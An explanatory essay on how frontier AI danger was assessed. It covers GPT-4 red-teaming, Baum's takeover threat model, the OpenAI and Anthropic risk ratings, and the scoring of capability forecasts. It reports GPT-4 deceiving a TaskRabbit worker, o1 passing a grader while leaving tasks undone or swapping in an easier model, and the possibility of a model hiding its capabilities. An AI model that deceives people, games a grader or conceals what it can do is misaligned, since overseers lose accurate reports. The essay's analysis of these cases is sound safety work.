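One chemist's red-teaming experiment suggested that GPT-4 could do more when connected to software for searching the literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a leukemia drug, the combined system found alternative chemicals that were for sale. OpenAI pointed out that people could use the same method to look for substitutes for a dangerous compound, and argued that developers should test powerful models together with the systems around them.

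GPT-4 was less impressive at hacking. It could explain some flaws in a program if the code was short enough, but it was poor at writing code to exploit them. It could write convincing phishing emails when the user supplied background on the target. OpenAI judged that it was not vastly better in this area than earlier models.

Outsiders had few ways to check any of this or to estimate what a larger model might do. *GPT-4* describes the model's abilities at length, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

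The forecasters whom OpenAI consulted about the launch considered a different danger, a race between developers. OpenAI had chosen them for their records in competitive forecasting. They predicted that a further six-month delay would slow the race. This is sometimes taken as advice to wait, but they were forecasting only the effect of a delay, and may have thought the benefits of releasing outweighed the benefit of slowing the race. OpenAI did not explain in the system card why it went ahead in March. It said that concern about racing was one reason it had already spent six months on safety work, and it called its method of forecasting such effects experimental. It also doubted that a quiet launch would help much once people could try the new abilities.

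The forecasters' prediction is some evidence that waiting would have reduced competitive pressure. It can't show that the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause would have worked, because the forecasters considered delaying the release of a finished model, while the institute's proposal would have paused the training of new ones.

### How far the models were from a takeover

ARC had tested one route to losing control. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, asked more generally what an AI would need in order to take over the world, and how much of it the models of the day had. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, took six abilities from earlier theoretical work and compared each with published evidence:

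- **Improving its own intelligence.** Models had generated practice problems that made them better at coding or mathematics. But the main advances still came from companies spending heavily on computing power and research.
- **Strategy.** Models were poor at planning. In early experiments, researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words reversed, as "Alice likes Bob" does, and it offered "We need both to survive".
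- **Manipulating people.** GPT-4 had deceived the TaskRabbit worker, and stronger models did better than weaker ones in a game about concealing a killer's identity.
- **Hacking.** Models were useful tools for human attackers, but there was no sign that they could run a serious operation by themselves.
- **Inventing technology.** They could assist scientists, though Meta withdrew a science model called Galactica after three days because it made up false science.
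- **Economic productivity.** They made some workers more productive, especially less skilled ones, but they were unreliable and their developers were losing money.

The seventh item on Baum's list is dangerous goals, and the risk depends on it as well as on the abilities:

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

R, the risk of a takeover catastrophe, is P_T multiplied by P_K. P_T is the probability that an AI is able to take over, which depends on the six abilities C1 to C6. P_K is the probability that an AI with that ability would use it and cause a catastrophe, which depends on its goals, C7. Because R cannot exceed P_T, a P_T of 1 in 10,000 would keep the risk at or below 1 in 10,000 whatever the AI's goals. Baum did not put numbers into the formula because too little was known about how the abilities combine.

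Baum concluded that the probability that existing models could take over was low, "perhaps very low". Their weakness in planning was the most important reason, since it is hard to imagine a takeover without strategy. He did not put the probability at zero, because researchers might have missed some ability, the list might leave out an easier route, and a deceptive model might hide what it could do. That last possibility is hard to rule out for any AI, so it isn't much evidence about GPT-4 in particular.

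Baum's analysis was much less reassuring about future models. He suspected that the methods behind language models had fundamental limits, but experts disagreed and the models had already surprised people. He recommended watching whether the listed abilities grew and being ready to halt development if they did. Without such signs, he thought more drastic measures might not be justified, such as Yudkowsky's proposal for a moratorium backed by airstrikes, which could raise the risk of nuclear war.

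This is a sensible way to worry about later models without being alarmed by the current one, but rapid progress could weaken it. Baum's paper is dated July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the preview version of o1. Solving mathematics problems is much easier than outwitting people who are trying to stop you, so o1's skill at mathematics did not close the gap in strategy, but it made that gap less reassuring. Baum had also written that he would be much more concerned if language models were doing most of the work of improving language models. They had not clearly reached that point by November 2026, but METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is the kind of change he wanted people to watch for.

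### o1 and Deep Research at "Medium"

By 2024 OpenAI had a policy, the Preparedness Framework, under which it rated each model's danger as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A committee called the Safety Advisory Group decided the ratings after reviewing the tests. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could keep developing one only if it was rated High or below.

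GPT-4o, the general model that came before o1, had given the committee little reason to worry. OpenAI rated it Low for biological threats. OpenAI also reported that in 100 trials the model never completed the tasks used as proxies for autonomous replication, although it completed some of the smaller steps.

OpenAI raised the chemical and biological rating to Medium for the preview version of o1 in September 2024 and kept it there in the system card for the full model that December (OpenAI, 2024). It had found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which was its definition of Medium in this area. The company thought the risk was limited because such experts already knew most of what they needed. But OpenAI itself made a claim about later models, saying that the ability might be a "leading indicator of future developments".

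The evidence came from about ten sets of tests, many of them on a version of o1 without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In one, 46 biology experts compared the model's answers with human experts' answers to long questions about biological threats. They preferred o1's answer 75% of the time for accuracy and 80% for how easy it would be to carry out in a laboratory. In another, six biologists used o1 for a week. All said it sped up their research, and two said it helped significantly in finding information they would not have found online.

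o1 did worse on other tests. On 108 questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, it scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. Specialists used 34 scenarios to test whether it could help create new chemical or biological threats. They rated 22 of them Medium, 12 Low and none High, and OpenAI reported no significant uplift in designing new threats that would work. o1 could not reliably do a laboratory assistant's computer work, and it failed every attempt to order DNA.

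These results support the Medium rating fairly well but are less clear about novices. OpenAI stated that o1 did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the model could not replace hands-on laboratory skill. That is reasonable, but none of the tests in the card had novices try laboratory work with o1's help, so OpenAI ruled out this greater danger with more confidence than its tests allowed. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a response to the same rating for the preview version in September, makes the related point that a finding about trained experts does not show whether the model can help a layperson.

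The company warned readers to treat all its results as a lower bound, because better prompting, more fine-tuning or a better surrounding program might bring out abilities the testers had missed. For example, when METR tested an early version of o1 with a simple program around it, o1 seemed to do worse than a model that was already public. After METR adapted the program, o1 did better than that public model and about as well as people who had two hours for each task. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model misused its tools.

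OpenAI rated o1 Low on autonomy. The tests resembled ARC's, with tasks such as renting computing power and setting up a language model on a server. o1 sometimes passed the automatic grader, but staff who read the transcripts found that it had left major parts of the work undone. In several attempts it had installed an easier model than the one assigned. Nearly two years after ARC's test, a much stronger model was good at many of the component steps but still could not do the main tasks reliably.

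OpenAI released o1 with a Medium rating but strengthened its safeguards in response. The company monitored more closely for misuse in weapons and persuasion, the two areas rated Medium. It also filtered dangerous material from the training data, used other programs to detect unsafe requests and trained o1 to reason about the company's safety rules before answering.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers the next release, in February 2025. Deep Research used an early version of o3 to search the internet, read what it found and write a report. Testers used specially built programs to bring out the model's abilities, and OpenAI rated the system Medium in all four risk areas. Chemical and biological risk had also been Medium for o1, while cybersecurity and autonomy had been Low. OpenAI did not place Deep Research at the next level for biology, which covered helping novices create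 known threats. The company had again found limited danger, and its unchanged release rule allowed it to go ahead.

### Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below one. The policy grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under ASL-2, which applied to all of Anthropic's earlier models, the company trained a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarded its parameters against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 protections had to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

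Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing these measures before its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, needed them, because it expected that a model released in the near future might. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required ASL-3. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that the model had not technically passed the threshold, but the company could not rule out the danger.

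Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time as Opus 4 and ran the same tests on both. It cleared Sonnet 4, the weaker model, and kept it under ASL-2, but it could not clear Opus 4. This suggests that the uncertainty about Opus 4 came at least partly from what the model could do, and not only from excessive caution that would apply to any new model.

Because of this decision, Anthropic made the model harder to use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of its case that these safeguards were good enough. Anthropic also limited the flow of data out of its network to make it harder to steal the model's parameters unnoticed. Outsiders had less information with which to check Anthropic's conclusion that ASL-4 was unnecessary. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*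 points out that the company had not publicly defined that level.

A month later, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology, as Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company described having experts attack its safeguards and said it was investing in laboratory studies of how well novices do on harmless tasks. It was already putting protections in place while that research continued. By then OpenAI had also changed its framework. According to the rule that BGR quotes, the company could sell a model that reached High only once it was confident that it had reduced the risks enough.

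The first system to receive the rating was ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. It could use a web browser and run commands on a computer to carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI defined High as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. In the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, the company acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" of this ability and was applying the rating as a precaution. GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same reason, in almost the same words, for treating the model's reasoning version as High.

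The rating activated the safeguards that OpenAI had prepared for High models. Their value depends partly on how long an attack would take. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports OpenAI's finding that someone trying to make a weapon would probably have to return to the system repeatedly over weeks or months. A company that monitors its users would have many chances to notice. The nonprofit also took the rating as a sign that the agent might help novices, not as proof that it could.

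A High rating refers to a greater danger than a Medium rating, but it doesn't necessarily rest on stronger evidence. OpenAI had better evidence for rating o1 Medium than for rating GPT-5 High. It had watched experts get useful help from o1. It rated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 High because it was no longer willing to assume that novices would not get useful help from them.

Baum found it plausible that developers encourage fear of AI to make their models seem more advanced, but noted that corporations have usually played risks down to protect their reputations and avoid regulation. Each company also has reasons to rate its models as more or less dangerous, since a high rating may attract attention but also means more safeguards and more refusals for legitimate users. The admission that there was no definitive evidence makes pure publicity a less likely explanation for the ratings, although they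 are still not independent.

### Which claims the tests supported

The tests gave almost no support to the claim that GPT-4 itself was catastrophically dangerous. It could not replicate itself, it was poor at exploiting software, and on weapons it mostly sped up research and gave unreliable instructions. ARC had not tested the final model or fine-tuned any version, so nobody could reasonably have called GPT-4 proven safe in March 2023. But the model had clearly failed the tests ARC did run, and the burden of proof was on anyone who thought it would succeed in the missing experiments. Nobody had much evidence that it would.

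The tests offered limited evidence for the claim about GPT-4's successors. GPT-4 could deceive a stranger, do some parts of a larger task and use specialist tools that other people had built. It was reasonable to think that a better model would combine more of these abilities. But the tests could not show when that would happen, because ARC had results for only one generation of models, which was not enough to estimate a rate of improvement. Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years and Christiano's percentages had to rest on other evidence.

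The claim for precaution had the most support. OpenAI had listed the experiments needed for a reliable judgement, then released GPT-4 before anyone had done them. This is a strong reason to finish such tests before a release and repeat them on each stronger model. It is a much weaker reason to stop all training of models more powerful than GPT-4, as the Future of Life Institute wanted, because developers can fill a gap in one model's tests by testing that model.

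With the reasoning models, the claim that the model itself was dangerous became harder to dismiss, but nobody confirmed it. OpenAI found that o1 could help people who were already experts. OpenAI and Anthropic later reported that they could not exclude serious danger from ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Opus 4. Those reports partly reflected the models and partly the tests, since a weak test cannot rule out much. Anyone who cited these ratings in 2025 as proof that AI could now give a novice a biological weapon was claiming more than either company had found.

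The claim about successors gained the most support. OpenAI's ratings rose from Low for GPT-4o to Medium for o1 to High for ChatGPT agent in little more than a year, and the company had told the public to expect High before it gave that rating. This is better evidence of a trend than anything available for GPT-4, even though OpenAI rated its own models, changed the rules along the way, and gave the High rating as a precaution. It would have been reasonable to treat o1's Medium rating as an early warning, since OpenAI had described it in much the same terms.

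By the summer of 2025 both companies had accepted a version of the case for precaution and were acting on it without proof of danger. They kept training models and released them with added safeguards. This was far less disruptive than a moratorium, so it took less evidence to justify.

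## Scoring forecasts of AI capability against results

People who treated GPT-4 as a warning about its successors were partly making a claim about how fast AI would improve. Most of them gave no dates, but other people made numerical forecasts of AI progress, and researchers have compared many of those forecasts with the results. Although the comparisons cover test scores and revenue far more than danger, they can still show whether a careful person in 2022 or 2024 should have expected fast progress.

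### How to score a probability

Someone who gives an event a 70% chance is not simply right if it happens and wrong if it doesn't. The usual way to grade the forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so anyone with real knowledge should average less than that. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse, because someone who rightly believes 70% can expect an average of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.25 by claiming 90%.

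One can compare two forecasters by dividing the probability the first gave to what happened by the probability the second gave. If the first gave 40% and the second 10%, the outcome favours the first by 4 to 1. When questions are independent, their ratios multiply.

Forecasters usually predict a number, such as a test score, by spreading their probability over a range of values, and the result lands at some percentile of that distribution. If they judge their own uncertainty well, about half the results will land above their median and about one in ten outside their 90% range. A single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but repeated misses on the same side are a sign of bias.

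### The contests that came before GPT-4

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the prediction platform Hypermind to commission forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022 the forecasters expected 57.1% on MMLU and 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best scores were 67.5% and 50.3%, both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasts were closer on video recognition, where AI scored 75.3% against a forecast of 73.0%, and on recognising images altered to fool it, where AI scored 66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%.

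The prize money was small, so the forecasters may not have tried hard. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026, and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. The prize forecasters were also unlucky, because the record MATH score came out on the day the question closed. The best score a day earlier was about 7%, which would have made their forecasts look a little too optimistic.

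Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second round in July 2022. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4%, fell at the 66th (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, although they had an extra month of information.

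Two questions are a small sample, but Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check that too. He had expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because developers would build larger models. This was broadly correct, though he forgot that they would also train the models on more data. Someone who followed the field closely could therefore predict GPT-4's exam results fairly well eight months before its release.

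### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast threats to humanity and many nearer, more ordinary developments. By 2025 the organisers had results for 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes, one of which concerns QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

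| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four questions were independent, the combined evidence would be the product of the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

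Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because the questions were not independent. The same advances in language models raised all four results. In the extreme case, models would either improve quickly and achieve all four outcomes or improve slowly and achieve none. The first outcome would then predict the other three, so the four together would count as only one observation, with a ratio between 2 and 4. The real figure lies between that and 65. Multiplying also implies that the superforecasters gave all four outcomes together a chance of about 3 in 100,000, but they would surely have given a higher figure if someone had asked them about the whole set.

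The experts' own figures look low partly because of hindsight. The percentages for the three benchmarks are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one. Because the threshold is set afterwards, at the actual score, even an excellent forecaster would give such results only 50% on average. With figures between 21% and 44%, the experts only slightly underestimated progress. The Olympiad result surprised both groups much more.

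The experts and superforecasters tied across all 38 questions. The experts' advantage on AI disappeared partly because they also expected fast progress in green technology, which did not happen. They predicted a price of $3.50 per kilogram for hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price in 2024 was $7.50. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may just have been more optimistic about technology in general, which happened to help on the AI questions.

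Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both methods. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. In 2023, extending the trend was therefore about as useful as asking an expert for predicting how good GPT-4's successors would be.

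The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on extinction to trust, but they found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's mind. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near term, which leaves little to score them on. Some of the organisers had foreseen this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which warned that tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The next large batch of questions will resolve in 2030.

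### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A later survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, covered OpenAI's danger ratings as well as benchmarks. Its 421 respondents came mostly from social media and a newsletter. Three quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI published the results. The starting levels below include the scores that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024.

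| Question | Starting level | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
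| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rises to Medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rises to High | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI's persuasion rating rises to High | Medium | 40% chance | None, as OpenAI dropped the category |
| OpenAI's autonomy rating rises to Medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
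| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The largest miss was on hacking, where some respondents had not extended the existing trend and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. Respondents had advantages over the forecasters of 2022, since they were looking only a year ahead and had much more data on how quickly scores rise. Those who expected AI to overtake people by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

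Forecasts on the three danger-rating questions that resolved have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of about 0.26. Answering 50% each time would have scored a slightly better 0.25. The 0.49, which makes up most of the total, came from the 30% forecast for a High rating in the category that includes biology. Epoch AI says respondents doubted that models could give people without expertise meaningful help with weapons in this category, and that this doubt turned out to be wrong.

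OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution because it could not rule the danger out. The respondents underestimated how soon this would happen, which matters for rules that depend on such ratings, but nobody had shown that they were wrong about what the models could do.

Respondents also greatly underestimated revenue. The survey's starting figure was several months old, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. Even so, revenue grew almost fivefold in the year, while many had assumed it would double or triple. This group, which had a strong interest in AI danger, predicted the technology well but expected the public to worry much more than it did.

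### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month since 2025. The institute also collects forecasts from the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the organisers can see how views change and, eventually, who was right.

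In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert forecast as 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast soon after the survey closed. However, a reader of the report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, each worth almost 7 percentage points.

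Other LEAP forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about the future of AI, reviewed them in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He recalls forecasting 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April. Todd forecast six hours, which still looked about right in October.

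Todd thinks these errors came partly from thinking in percentage points. Steady progress usually produces an S-shaped curve on a benchmark, so a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. It helps to convert scores to odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% before o3 to about 40% a year later. Adding points at the same rate for nine more months gives 68%, while multiplying the odds at the same rate gives 90%, much closer to the actual 94%. But starting from o3's 24% instead of 2% would give only 54% by the same method, so forecasters still have to judge which trend to extend.

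The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

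In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd chose which forecasts to review and included his own, but he reports his own errors. Of the five formal forecasts he made for LEAP, three were within his stated range and two were much too slow. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

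People can easily declare a forecast wrong too early. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But the plausible range for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model, and it acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. By November, on harder tasks, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to the 24 hours Cotra had first predicted. The comparison is inconclusive because the tasks had changed, but the January forecast looks much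 better than it did in March.

### AI 2027 and other forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate AI research and then surpass people at everything by the end of 2027. Its predictions are unusually specific. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and calculated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. If the scenario had AI reaching some level after six months and this actually took nine, the pace was 6/9, or 67%.

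They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Averaging the predictions individually instead of by category gives 75%. Revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario, but progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Time horizons kept up with the forecast the authors had meant to publish, but progressed at only 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error. By July 2026, their preliminary estimate of the overall pace had risen to 75%.

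Events had therefore lagged behind *AI 2027*, though by less than many critics would have guessed. The scenario described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events. Such a path is normally faster than the median forecast, because delays can be much longer than any time saved, so some lag was likely even if the authors were right.

In November 2026 the comparison reversed on one important measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to the estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR thought perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4%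 even in their most aggressive forecast.

It is too early to score the forecast as a miss with any confidence, though a miss would be a striking underestimate by people with a reputation for expecting too much. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

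Other forecasters overestimated progress, some by a wide margin. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists Elon Musk's claim that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026, which looks wrong because models still do badly on tasks that need judgement. Greenblatt argued for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, which was about four times too long. An early analysis of AI forecasts on Metaculus found weak evidence that the crowd expected more progress than occurred. Since 2021, however, benchmark forecasts have mostly predicted too little progress, and almost all of the larger errors have been in that direction. Someone who heard in 2023 that much stronger models were only a few years away had better reason to believe it than most forecasts suggested.

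### Were GPT-4 and o1 capability jumps?

The best evidence on whether GPT-4 beat the earlier trend comes from forecasts that people made before OpenAI released it.

One forecast of GPT-4's performance appeared in February 2023, a month before the model's release. The forecaster estimated how much computing power OpenAI had used, worked out from scaling laws how well the model would predict text, and converted that into an MMLU score. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* compares the forecast of 79.4% with the actual score of 86.4%. The forecaster had underestimated the computing power by a factor of about four, which may explain part of the gap.

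The forecaster and a commenter disagreed about the size of the error. The forecaster put it at 8%, dividing the difference between the forecast and actual scores by the actual score. The commenter replied that the forecast had GPT-4 getting 20.6% of the questions wrong when it actually got 13.6% wrong, so it predicted about 50% more mistakes than GPT-4 made. The commenter's measure is better near the top of a scale, where scores have little room left to rise. GPT-4 beat the forecast by either measure. Its score was also within Steinhardt's range, at his 66th percentile, so it was a moderate surprise.

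METR's time horizons, calculated years later, suggest the same. In METR's original figures, the 50% horizon was 9 seconds for GPT-3 in May 2020, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. From GPT-3 to GPT-4 it doubled about five times in 34 months, or roughly once every seven months, the same rate that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. Three of those doublings came in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which looks like a jump but returned the horizon to its trend after only two doublings in the previous 22 months. An updated version of GPT-4 reached 9 minutes that November in the original figures, though METR's revised figures put both versions at 4 minutes.

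People who tried GPT-4 in March 2023 were right that it was much better than the chatbot they had used that winter. Some concluded that AI had suddenly begun to improve faster, but judging by these measures, it had not. The long-term trend was alarming enough for anyone who took it seriously, but it had been visible before GPT-4.

For o1 the evidence of a jump is stronger. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

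score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Fitting these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks puts the models on one scale. This works even for models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

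On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.97, and o1 at its high setting 2.28. Before April 2024, the best models were gaining about 0.35 units a year. At that rate, a model released two months after the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored about 2.03. The full o1, which OpenAI released that December, scored 0.25 higher, putting it more than eight months ahead of the old trend.

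Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their best estimate for when the change began is April 2024, five months before the first version of o1. But when they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked which ones best predicted later results. On three of its four measures, the best description was one straight line for ordinary models and a separate line for reasoning models, which began higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning puzzles with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers had not trained models for such conditions, and the researchers had only about a year of earlier data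 to compare with.

This adds to the claim about successors, because a single jump from o1 would only have brought later models forward by some months, while a faster trend keeps shortening the time available to prepare. Signs of a faster trend were publicly visible by the end of 2025.

METR's time horizons have since continued on the faster path. Doubling every seven months means roughly tripling every year. After METR introduced longer tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that growth had risen to about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up more of developers' spending on computing power. Growth had not slowed by November, when Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year.

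### Criticisms of the trend lines

Weaknesses in the measure behind METR's graph matter because the graph has become the usual picture of AI progress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has also called the measure the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

Growth might be levelling off even if the graph doesn't show it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. They argued that two S-curves, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning, can look like steady exponential growth until both flatten. They did not offer this as a firm forecast, but their first curve implies one. A curve of this type is halfway to its maximum when it begins to slow, and the best horizons in mid-2025 were around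 two hours, so the maximum would be about four. Claude Opus 4.6 refuted that curve in the month the paper came out, because even the bottom of its plausible range was above four hours. The more general point still holds, because growth that depends on a series of new methods will slow if researchers stop finding them, and past data can't show when that will be.

Another objection is that much of the evidence comes from one organisation. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited a selection of public measurements and found that METR had produced 73% of them, so any bias in METR's tasks or methods would affect most of the record. Costa also compared seven models on the old and new versions of METR's test and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Some of the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore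 have come from the change of test, though seven models are too few to be sure how much.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing seems more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the calculation while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be more than twice as long or less than half as long if METR had timed unusually slow or fast people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

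The most serious criticism is that test tasks differ from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared projections from the graph with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. A projection based on Epoch AI's index gave September's best models an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes).

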